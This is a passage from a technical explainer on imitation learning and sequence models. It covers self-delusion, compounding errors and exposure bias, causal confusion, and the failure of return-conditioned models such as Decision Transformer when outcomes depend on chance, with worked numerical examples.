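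The calculation describes only a belief that has already settled. Early luck can still lead a learner to the right arm, as it did in one of the three sample runs. The calculation also assumes that the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, which a language model may not do. If a model did, and conditioned on its own answers, the customer's corrections in the cheeseburger conversation would prevail only if customers in the training data were more reliable about menus than restaurant staff, but staff usually know the menu better.

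### When the control rule falls short

A model that treats its actions as interventions avoids the delusion, but it may still fail to learn what it needs. If it does learn, it only ends up acting like the expert. In the five-armed example, a model that is certain arm 1 is best still pulls it only 60% of the time, because it copies the expert's mistakes.

Ortega and Braun prove that the control rule converges to the right expert's behaviour if there are finitely many possible worlds and two conditions hold. The first, boundedness, requires the accumulated evidence for the true world over each rival to stay within a fixed distance of its average. An unlucky streak then cannot push the probability of the true world towards zero, so the agent still sometimes acts as the right expert would. This matters because some false hypotheses make wrong predictions only in situations that the right expert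 would visit.

The other condition is consistency. If two possible worlds look the same as long as the agent behaves like the expert for the true one, the experts for both worlds must behave the same way. Suppose a robot has two maps of a building that agree about the ground floor but differ about the upper floor. If the experts for both maps stay on the ground floor but one patrols clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the robot never learns which map is right and may keep changing direction. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) connects this condition to the sure-thing principle of decision theory, which says, roughly, that a difference irrelevant to a decision should not change it.

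Read literally, the theorem's boundedness condition excludes the slot-machine game, the example that best illustrates the rule, because luck in that game adds up like a series of coin flips and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) later proved a much more general result. It shows that a variant of Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the best policy on average, even with infinitely many possible worlds and facts that stay partly hidden.

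Feedback can take a long time to correct a false belief. Ortega and Braun compare their control rule with Bayes-optimal control, which chooses the plan with the highest expected reward and takes into account what each action would reveal. In their example, one world gives a reward after k presses of button A in a row, and any press of B resets the count. The other world is the same with the buttons swapped. A Bayes-optimal agent presses A k times and then knows which world it is in. An agent using the control rule draws a new assumption about which world it is in at every step. It gives each world a probability of ½ until a reward arrives, so it presses A and B at random and needs about 2ᵏ presses to produce an unbroken run by chance. For k = 10, that is about 1,000 presses instead of 10.

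A self-deluded agent would do better here in half of the games. After pressing A once, it would conclude that it was in the world that rewards A and keep pressing it. The task requires persistence, which the false belief happens to provide. But if ten presses of A bring no reward, the Bayes-optimal agent also knows what to do next, while the self-deluded agent has already ruled out the other world. Ortega and Braun suggest keeping each random assumption for several steps, although they note that this can also fail if the required run keeps getting longer.

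The control rule needs far less calculation than finding a Bayes-optimal plan. In general, the calculation needed to find such a plan grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five arms with two possible outcomes allow ten combinations per pull, or 10²⁰ possible histories over 20 pulls. Slot machines have a shortcut, called Gittins indices, which Ortega and Braun used for comparison on machines with ten arms. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each, the control rule did clearly worse than the Gittins method at the beginning but chose as well by the end. The indices took several hours to compute in advance, while the control rule needed no preparation. A simpler method, which usually pulled the arm that looked best and occasionally tried another at random, found the best arm only about 60% of the time.

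Learning cannot make up for some losses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent in an arbitrary world can fall into a trap it can never escape. An agent that has to explore such a world risks a permanent loss, so no method can guarantee that its average loss per step will shrink to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* gives that guarantee only for worlds in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

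### What the learner must be able to find out and undo

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* extends the argument to learners that do not calculate probabilities explicitly. In its analysis, whether a learner's average reward approaches the expert's over a long episode depends on two properties of the task.

The first is identifiability, which means that the history eventually reveals what the learner needs to know about the hidden variable. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a driver who misses a stop sign but can still infer from other cars' braking that it is time to stop. This works because the sign stays in place and keeps affecting what the driver sees.

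A hidden variable that keeps changing may never become clear, even with more observations. Swamy and colleagues describe a pilot who tries to fly a drone straight through persistent wind, but the recordings show it swerving. A learner that does not know about the wind may copy the swerves as if the pilot had intended them, and drift even further off course when the wind blows again. Their method separates the pilot's intentions from the effect of the wind by comparing each movement with earlier positions, which later wind cannot have influenced.

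The other property is recoverability. The paper measures it by H, the greatest total loss a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. On the slot machine, H is small because a bad pull wastes one turn and leaves the machine unchanged.

For an on-policy learner, the long-run gap between its average reward and the expert's is at most H times its remaining error, so early mistakes no longer count. For an off-policy learner, the corresponding upper bound is the sum of all its errors from the first step onwards. That includes its worst errors, which it makes at the beginning, before it has had a chance to identify the hidden variable.

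The paper's cliff example shows that the weaker guarantee can reflect a real loss. At step t, a learner steps off the edge with probability 1/(t + 1), and after a fall it receives no further reward. Its error rate shrinks towards zero and is 0.1% by step 1,000, but its chance of having survived that long is 1 in 1,001. The example has no hidden variable, so the learner fails because it cannot undo a mistake, not because it holds a false belief.

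### Simulated runners

Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated bodies that had to run at a target speed. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the target was between 0 and 3. The expert was given the target, while the learner was given only whether it was currently running too fast or too slowly. For Ant, which has four legs, the target was between 0 and 1.5. The learner was given no information about the target for the first 200 steps, and then was given the target itself. The experts' average scores were 560 for HalfCheetah and 300 for Ant.

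For each body, the team trained some networks by behaviour cloning on 25 recordings of up to 1,000 steps. They trained others with DAgger, an on-policy method in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the action it should have taken. Some networks received only the current situation. Others also received a short history of the last five situations and the last four actions.

Adding a history lowered behaviour cloning's average score on both bodies, even though the history contains clues about the hidden target. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and its networks with a history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than those without one. The team ran each comparison four times. DAgger had the same computing budget as behaviour cloning but also received expert advice on about 200 new runs, so the difference between the methods could come from seeing more situations as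 well as from how they treat past actions. The drop within behaviour cloning is stronger evidence, because those networks learned from the same recordings with and without the history.

This result fits the theory of self-delusion, but it has another possible explanation. Swamy notes that an expert's actions usually change little from moment to moment, so a network can predict them well by copying the previous action. This does no harm while the previous action is the expert's, but when it is the network's own bad first guess, the network repeats the guess without having formed any belief about a hidden target. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both kinds of latching as effects of a hidden common cause, as when an unseen hazard makes a driver brake and also turns on the brake light in the recordings. The two kinds then have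 the same mathematical form, but we can't tell from that form which one a particular network has learned.

In the Ant experiment, the networks could read the target speed after step 200, so they no longer had to infer it from their own actions. A problem caused only by self-delusion should have ended then. All the networks' errors did fall, but they fell much further with DAgger than with behaviour cloning. Something other than a false belief about the target must therefore have kept the cloned networks from acting like the expert. The most likely causes are the copying habit and the unfamiliar positions their earlier mistakes had put them in.

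## How do errors build up when nothing is hidden?

In the Ant experiment, the cloned networks performed poorly even when their inputs included the target speed, so a wrong inference about a hidden fact was not their only problem. A model that has all the information the expert had can still go wrong because its outputs affect its later inputs. An early mistake can lead to a situation that its training data rarely covered, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the model's inputs in use differ from those in training, although the right response to each input stays the same. In text generation, the same problem is called exposure bias. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, credit a 1989 paper by Pomerleau with first observing the problem in imitation learning.

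### A constant chance of error

The simplest estimate of how errors add up leaves out feedback. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of making no errors in t steps is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, to 37% after 100 and to 0.7% after 500. With p = 0.999, it takes about 693 steps to fall to one half. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues note in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that pessimists about language models often cite this calculation.

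The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Reading pᵗ as the chance of success also assumes that the model cannot recover from an error, so a single one ruins the result.

Errors can build up much less when a model is able to recover from them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning at each step. It will almost never complete 500 steps without going off track, but in the long run it will be on track 91% of the time, because 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.91. If it could never return, that share would fall towards zero.

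The share of answers without errors also depends on whether errors are independent. If 100-step answers contain one error on average and the errors are independent, about 37% of the answers contain none. If the errors come in clusters of ten, about 90% contain none and the rest contain at least ten errors each. A feedback loop produces such clusters because one error leads to others.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a few tokens (words or parts of words) in a long text determine whether it is right. If a text of 1,000 tokens depends on ten of them, and the model gets each of those ten right 99% of the time, the chance that the text is right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The simple estimate, which requires all 1,000 tokens to be right, gives 0.004%. The argument applies better to an essay than to a long multiplication, where every digit has to be right.

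### From one mistake to the next

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many errors can build up when mistakes lead to more mistakes. Suppose a learner imitates an expert for T steps and, in the situations the expert gets into, chooses a different action from the expert's with an average probability of ε. Until its first mistake, the learner is in those same situations, so its chance of making the first mistake at a given step is at most its error rate for that step. These rates add up to Tε over all T steps, so the chance that it makes any mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, for a total of at most T wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

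Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks reach this limit. Suppose T is 100 and the learner takes a wrong turn at the first step in 10% of its runs. It makes no other mistakes on the expert's route, so its average error rate there is only 0.1%. If it never recovers from the wrong turn, it averages 10% × 100 = 10 wrong steps per run, while multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would give only 0.1.

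They also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula fits a model that keeps track of whether a light is on or off. If the model misses one press of the switch, all its later answers are wrong until another mistake happens to put it right again. With an error rate of 1%, the expected number of wrong answers is:

| Length of sequence | If the model always sees the correct previous item | If it sees its own previous answer | Upper limit T²ε |
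|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

At first, doubling the sequence length more than triples the number of wrong answers. In long sequences the model is wrong about half the time, so wrong answers increase only in proportion to the length.

A learner does better if it is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. Let ε now be its error rate in those situations, and let u, which Swamy and colleagues call H, be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues compare a series of runs in which the learner takes the first 0, 1, 2, and so on up to all T steps, and the expert takes the rest. Each additional learner step adds at most u times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. The total extra cost is therefore at most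 uTε, which grows in proportion to T rather than T².

If the cost is the number of actions that differ from the expert's, u is at most 1. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps then means at most one wrong action on average, while the quadratic bound allows 100. At the edge of a cliff, where one mistake can affect every later step, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The quadratic bound uses the learner's error rate in the expert's situations, while the bound with u uses the rate in the learner's own situations, which is often higher for a cloned learner. Lowering that rate usually requires correcting the learner in its own situations, as DAgger does.

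Spencer and colleagues describe a middle case in which the recordings cover the learner's mistakes well enough to limit their effect. A pilot flying a drone through a forest may sometimes drift towards a tree and steer away again, so the recordings include examples of how to recover. If the learner gets into each situation at most C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most CuTε. With C = 5, this bound is five times the bound for a learner that has the same error rate in the situations it gets into itself, but it still grows only in proportion to T.

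They also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the simulated tasks commonly used to test imitation learning. A sufficiently flexible network could simply learn the expert's policy in these tasks, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method can cope with accumulating errors.

### Does a longer sequence have to be worse?

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster and colleagues (2024) instead assume a fixed number of training sequences, and find conditions under which sequence length does not matter. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain how this applies to language models.

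The result depends on log loss, the usual training measure for these models. An item's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its items' probabilities, so the items' log losses add up to the sequence's log loss. Minimising this sum in training fits the distribution of whole sequences, even though the model predicts one item at a time.

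Foster and colleagues assume that the training sequences are independent samples of the expert's behaviour. They also assume that the model is well specified, which means that one of the candidates that training can choose from matches the expert exactly. With N candidates and n training sequences, the following then holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

squared distance between the model's sequences and the expert's ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

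The distance here is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0034. If we score each whole sequence from 0 to 1, the model's average score is then at most 0.06 below the expert's, however long the sequences are.

This result doesn't contradict the quadratic bound. Longer training sequences contain more evidence against a wrong candidate, so if the number of candidates stays the same, the error rate per step falls as sequences get longer. The result also concerns one score for the whole sequence. If each step had its own score from 0 to 1, the total loss could still grow with the number of steps.

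In practice, a model is rarely well specified. A network of limited size cannot represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and a controller that receives only the current image cannot match a driver who remembers the last minute. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that error can then grow with sequence length again. If the best candidate's squared distance from the expert is ε², training with log loss can select a candidate whose squared distance exceeds ε² by a factor roughly proportional to the sequence length, until the distance approaches its maximum.

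One way this can happen is that log loss favours a candidate with small errors everywhere over one with large errors in a few places. Suppose every text has 1,000 words and training has to choose between two candidates:

- Candidate A is perfect for 99% of prompts. For the other 1%, it has an extra loss of 1 on every word, which makes an average of 10 per text.
- Candidate B has an extra loss of 0.005 on every word of every text, which makes 5 per text.

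Training selects B because its total loss is lower. But B's small errors add up over 1,000 words in every text, while A would write 99% of the texts perfectly. B's errors would hardly matter if the texts were ten words long.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method based on adding up a separate loss for each step can always avoid this dependence on length. A method that compares whole sequences can, but it requires too much computation to be practical. They acknowledge a weakness in the proof, which uses an example where the best candidate's squared distance is only 2⁻ᴴ for a sequence of H items. For 20 items that is about one in a million, and multiplying it by 20 still leaves a negligible error. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that every such method makes large errors in practice.

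### Does generated text get worse as it gets longer?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the effect directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained language models on Wikipedia articles, had them continue passages taken either from real articles or from the models' own output, and compared the next 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the models should have continued real text much better than their own, and the gap should have grown as the passages got longer.

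On standard automatic scores, the gap was about 1% or less. For most scores it did not grow as the passages got longer, but on one measure of diversity it rose from 0.2% at 20 words to 0.8% at 60. Passages of 80 and 100 words gave similar results. When people rated the continuations from 0 to 5, the gap was about 1% for quality and 3 to 4% for how well the new text fitted the passage. They may have rated fit lower partly because the model's passages were worse to begin with.

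The models could also recover from damaged input. He and colleagues found that real passages led to scores 6 to 10% higher than the same passages with their words shuffled, but this gap shrank as the models wrote more text. The researchers suggest that this ability to recover may stop ordinary errors from building up, since a model's own output is much less strange than a shuffled passage.

He et al. note that a model could pass their test by ignoring its input. Scores for general quality can also miss false statements. In one of their examples, a model continuing its own text about an air force officer wrote that he flew Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between this continuation and the continuation of the real article.

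In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found, by contrast, that errors do accumulate. They had a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue 20,000 passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used another copy of GPT-2, which they had trained further on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for an ideal writer. They then measured how far the small model's probabilities were from the stand-in's, both in real text and in the small model's own text. Without accumulation, the total error would be the same in both. It was larger in the model's own text, where it grew almost in proportion to the square of the text's length.

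The size of the excess depended on how the program picked each token from the model's probabilities:

| Method | Excess error in the model's own text | Repetition of four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Most probable of several candidate texts (beam search) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Random sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Random sampling with less probable tokens made more likely | 25% | 0.16 |

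Human text had a repetition score of 0.03. Since the model's weights were the same in every row, the differences must come from how the program chose tokens. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model from settling into a repetitive context. Even the largest excess is far below the theoretical worst case, in which feedback would make errors over 500 steps hundreds of times as large.

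They also found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, does not capture this problem. It correlated almost perfectly with the model's average error on real text (0.9997) but only weakly with its average error on its own text (0.40). A developer who looked only at perplexity could therefore miss that errors were building up.

Text length may explain part of the disagreement. He and colleagues used passages of up to 100 words, while Arora and colleagues studied texts about five times as long. If the 39% excess for random sampling built up steadily, it would have been about 5% after 60 tokens. That is closer to the gap of up to 3% that He and colleagues found when they compared probabilities instead of text quality. Another source of doubt is that the stand-in for the ideal writer was also a model trained on human text, so its probabilities may have been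 unreliable in the strange contexts that the small model produced.

Later experiments on exact, repetitive tasks found steeper declines. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an "accuracy cliff", where accuracy falls faster than pᵗ as length increases. It rules out limited context length as the main cause and describes the decline with a formula in which errors at different positions influence one another.

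But a model's reading of its own wrong answers cannot cause such a sharp drop in the share of flawless outputs, because the model has none to read until its first error, and after that the output is no longer flawless. For this share to fall faster than pᵗ, the error rate must rise while everything in the output is still correct. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a cause that fits. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier item influences the next prediction, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

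The formula has only two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, with some deviations. Showing that errors lead to more errors therefore requires a comparison with error-free contexts, as in experiments on self-conditioning, because a decline in accuracy with length is not enough evidence.

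### Brake lights and copied actions

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example in which a driving network learns the wrong cue. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from this light without paying attention to the road. When it drives, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to look for the pedestrian, and drives better as a result.

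They tested this idea by adding the previous action to the networks' input in several simple control tasks and video games. All the networks predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, these networks predicted the recorded actions better than the others but scored lower when they played.

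Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in a realistic driving game. De Haan and colleagues report that a network given the car's recent positions predicted the recordings better than one without them, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains why copying the previous action looks so successful in training. In a 100-step recording of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, a network that always repeats the driver's previous action would be wrong only once, when the driver stops braking, so it would be right about 99% of the time. But if the network drives the car itself, it keeps repeating its own braking and never sets off. The pᵗ estimate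 doesn't help here, because the network's one error is certain to come at the most important step, when the car should start moving.

To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained networks to control six simulated bodies using the current observation and the one before it. They then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted each action. In all six cases, the networks' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about a third of the expert's for HalfCheetah and less than a thirtieth for Humanoid. The more predictable a network's actions were compared with the expert's, the worse it tended to perform. Some HalfCheetah networks never started moving.

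Spencer and colleagues note that researchers observed copying in steering as early as 2006, years before similar reports about braking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related "inertia problem", in which a network that receives the car's speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

Spencer and colleagues dispute that these are failures of causal reasoning. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous situation and action as a confounder, but in their experiments the network's input included all the relevant variables. With unlimited data that covered every situation, including many in which the right action differs from the previous one, behaviour cloning would learn the right policy. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame covariate shift. The network makes its few errors when the driver changes what they are doing, and each error changes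 the network's next input.

They agree that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* gives the example of a model that learns to price airline tickets from records that leave out the seasonal patterns and outside events the experts knew about. So recordings with more sudden stops should help the network learn when to brake if its input shows the pedestrian, but may only strengthen its reliance on the brake light if the pedestrian is missing from the input.

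More data can also fail to help for a simpler reason. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot controller that could produce part of the correct output exactly by copying one of its inputs. Copying solved the training task perfectly, so no amount of similar data would discourage it. Researchers have found remedies for particular forms of copying, but the paper notes that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works for another.

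### Small errors in continuous actions

In the red-light example, the network either brakes or accelerates, so it can match the driver exactly most of the time. But a steering angle can take any value within a range, so the network's choice will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 0.12 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100.

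A learner's small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away if nobody interferes. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is controlling. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would make the other one unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates the recordings well will therefore make at least one of the systems unstable, and its small errors will then grow exponentially.

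The theorem covers learners whose chosen action changes smoothly with the situation, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the situation. It applies to every training method that uses only the expert's recordings, so a better method of that kind would not help, but a more complex policy can. In a simulation of a difficult but stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that an ordinary cloned network built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which can represent more complicated distributions of actions, did better. It improved further when it chose four or eight actions at once and carried them out without using new observations in between.

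Choosing several actions at once probably helps because the policy cannot react to its own errors in the meantime, which gives the stable system time to damp them. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy. This system was an especially hard case, but it shows that a controller's reactions can cause instability.

If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can in general avoid exponential growth in error. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning can work even in an unstable system if the expert's policy is smooth and keeps the system stable, and the recordings are varied enough. As with the drone pilot, the recordings then include examples of how to correct small deviations.

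Images are also continuous, so a video model that generates each frame from its own earlier frames can turn a slight error in colour or shape into a larger one. So can a world model, which predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. A robot receives a new camera image after every action, and the image shows where its mistakes have taken it. A video model that receives only its own frames has no such check, so it can correct a drift only if something in those frames looks wrong. But a frame can look realistic and still be inconsistent with the start of the video, for instance if a door has moved to another wall. Once the original frame is no longer in the context, the model cannot detect the change.

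## What goes wrong when a model is asked to act as if it will succeed?

If the players in the recordings differ in skill, behaviour cloning produces a policy that plays about as well as they do on average, even though some of the recorded games were much better. Goal conditioning is a way to get the better play out of these recordings. Engineers put each game's result at the start of its record and train a sequence model on both good and bad games. When the model plays, the engineers write "success" where the result would be, and the model samples the actions that usually came with success in the recordings. This works well if actions have predictable results. If chance plays a part, "success" is also evidence of good luck, and the model may be more likely to sample actions that needed luck to succeed.

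### Asking for a high score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind. The model's context contains the situations so far, the actions taken and, at each step, the return the model should still collect. A return is a total of rewards, such as points in a game. For tasks with only two outcomes, it can be 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program sets a target return, the model chooses an action, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target. If the target was 10 and the action earned 3, the target for the next action is 7.

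Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with random walks between points on a map. Most of the walks wander, but some happen to reach the destination quickly. A model trained on these walks can therefore find a short route when given a high target, even though none of the walks was generated to find one.

The target is hard to choose. A low target may lead the model to imitate mediocre games, while a very high one may be unlike anything in its training data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), engineers generally start with a target above the highest possible return, although setting it too high makes the model perform worse.

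### A gamble that looks like a good choice

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what such a model learns from unlimited data:

P(action | situation, return) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action)

The first factor is how often the recorded players chose the action, and the second is how often they then got exactly the return in question. The action's average return does not appear in the formula.

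One of their examples has a safe action and a gamble. Suppose the safe action always pays 0.9, while the gamble pays 1 in one case out of ten and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each action half the time. With a target of 1, the calculation is:

- Safe action: 0.5 × 0 = 0
- Gamble: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- P(gamble | return = 1) = 0.05 / (0 + 0.05) = 1

The model therefore always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, even though it could have earned 0.9 every time. As with the two boxes, more recordings would not help, because every recorded player who earned 1 had gambled.

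A target of 0.9 would solve this problem, but in other cases no target does. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and the recorded players chose the good one only 10% of the time. Wins after the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of all games, and wins after the bad action make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because these shares are equal, a model given "win" as its target chooses each action half the time and wins half its games. That is much more than the 18% the recorded players won, but far below the 90% it would win by always choosing the good action.

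The word "success" can also give a model false beliefs about hidden facts. In the game with the prize and the frog, this can happen even if the model was trained on players who were only guessing, which would otherwise keep it safe from self-delusion. Suppose each game's record begins with its result, and an engineer begins the model's own game with "success". If the model opens box 1, the only recorded games that fit are those with the prize in box 1, so the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although it is there only half the time. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action. In the recorded games, the prize's location helped cause the result, but when the model plays, the engineer has typed the result in advance without knowing where the prize is.

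### How much chance is too much?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model can fall short of its target. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, α the share of recordings that reached the target return, and H the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the program lowers the target by each reward received, then with unlimited data:

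average shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ε = 0.001, ten steps and a target that 10% of the recordings reached, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the recordings reached the target, the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the possible 10 and so rules nothing out. The shortfall is zero when outcomes don't depend on chance, but even a small amount of chance matters when the target is rare, because a large share of the recorded successes may have been lucky.

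*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an exact condition for a model to reach a target every time. Among the recorded games that reached the target, the environment must have behaved just as it does in general. The gamble violates this condition because everyone who gambled and earned 1 had won, while most gamblers lose. Paster and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested these models on simulated robots and video games with little or no randomness, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

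Their remedy, ESPER, uses one network to group the recorded games by how the player acted, regardless of luck. It then replaces each game's actual return with its group's average and trains the model on those averages. In the gamble above, every game in which the player gambled would be labeled 0.1, whether the player won or lost, and every safe game would be labeled 0.9. A model given a target of 0.9 then plays safe.

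Paster and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in three games, with three training runs each:

- In a simple gambling game, the safe action always paid 1. The Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with its best target, while ESPER averaged 1.
- In a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear in random places, the Decision Transformer reached the goal in 57% of games and ESPER in 81%. Giving the Decision Transformer 20 times as much data made no difference.
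- In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who used only that column and hoped for this mistake. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, ESPER averaged 0.99. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's best result as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, so it is unclear how much ESPER helped.

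ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment fairly well, and it is sensitive to its training settings. Yang and colleagues, who developed a related method called Dichotomy of Control, also found an error in ESPER's original proof. The corrected theorem requires a model that takes the whole history into account.

Some later improvements do not account for luck. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, set the target at each step to the best return that any recorded player later got from the same situation. This lets a model combine the good beginning of one game with the good ending of another. But in the gamble above, the best recorded return is 1, so a model that followed this rule literally would still gamble.

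An older alternative is to estimate each action's average return and choose the action with the highest estimate. A method of this kind also averaged 1 in the gambling game, though it did worse than ESPER in the other two games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists confusing luck with skill as a fundamental limitation of Decision Transformers that such methods do not share.

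### Expecting to play like everyone else

A model that receives "success" can also choose an action as if its later actions would be those of the average agent in the training data. Douglas and colleagues call this mistake predictor-policy incoherence. It concerns what the model itself will do next, whereas self-delusion concerns something already settled.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability ½, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence loses.

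Suppose the recorded players chose every card at random. Those who began with a diamond won only if their next two cards were also diamonds, which happened a quarter of the time. Those who began with a heart won half the time. For a model that receives "success", the probabilities of the first card are therefore:

- Diamond: ½ × ¼ = ⅛
- Heart: ½ × ½ = ¼
- P(diamond | success) = ⅛ / (⅛ + ¼) = ⅓

The model begins with a heart two times out of three. But when it begins with a diamond, it always wins, because the only successful games that began with a diamond continued with two more diamonds. The model chooses a diamond less often because random players usually don't follow it with two more, even though the model always would.

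Luck causes part of the error. If the calculation used the model's own later play, a diamond would win every time and a heart half the time, so the probability of starting with a diamond would be ½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔. The remaining third comes from hearts that happened to win. Incoherence then lowers the probability from ⅔ to ⅓.

Incoherence would do no harm here without chance. If a heart always lost, every successful game would consist of three diamonds, and the model would play perfectly from the start. The same holds in any game without chance or hidden facts, since a model that repeats what successful players did will also succeed. Incoherence therefore matters most when a safe-looking gamble competes with a plan that needs several good moves in a row. A sacrifice in chess may begin such a plan. If average players usually follow it up badly, a model that receives "win" will tend to avoid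 the sacrifice, even if the model would have found the right moves.

### Retraining on successes

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues analyze is to let the model play, keep the games it won, train it on those and repeat. In the model's first set of games, a third begin with a diamond and all of these win. Two thirds begin with a heart and half of these win, which is another third of all games. The wins are therefore split evenly between the two cards, and a model trained on them begins with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart:

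| Player | Begins with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the recordings | 1/2 | 38% |
| Model that receives "success" | 1/3 | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 75% |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 83% |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 90% |

After ten rounds, the model begins with a diamond 99.8% of the time.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy under the following assumptions:

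- The game has a fixed starting point and a finite number of steps, situations and actions.
- The reward is either 0 or 1, comes only at the end, and depends only on the last situation and action.
- The original policy gives every action some chance in every situation. Researchers call this full support.

The theorem also assumes that each round of training is exact, as if the model had unlimited games to learn from. Full support is necessary because retraining can only change the odds of actions that sometimes occur. If nobody in the recordings ever played three diamonds, the model could not learn that playing it wins.

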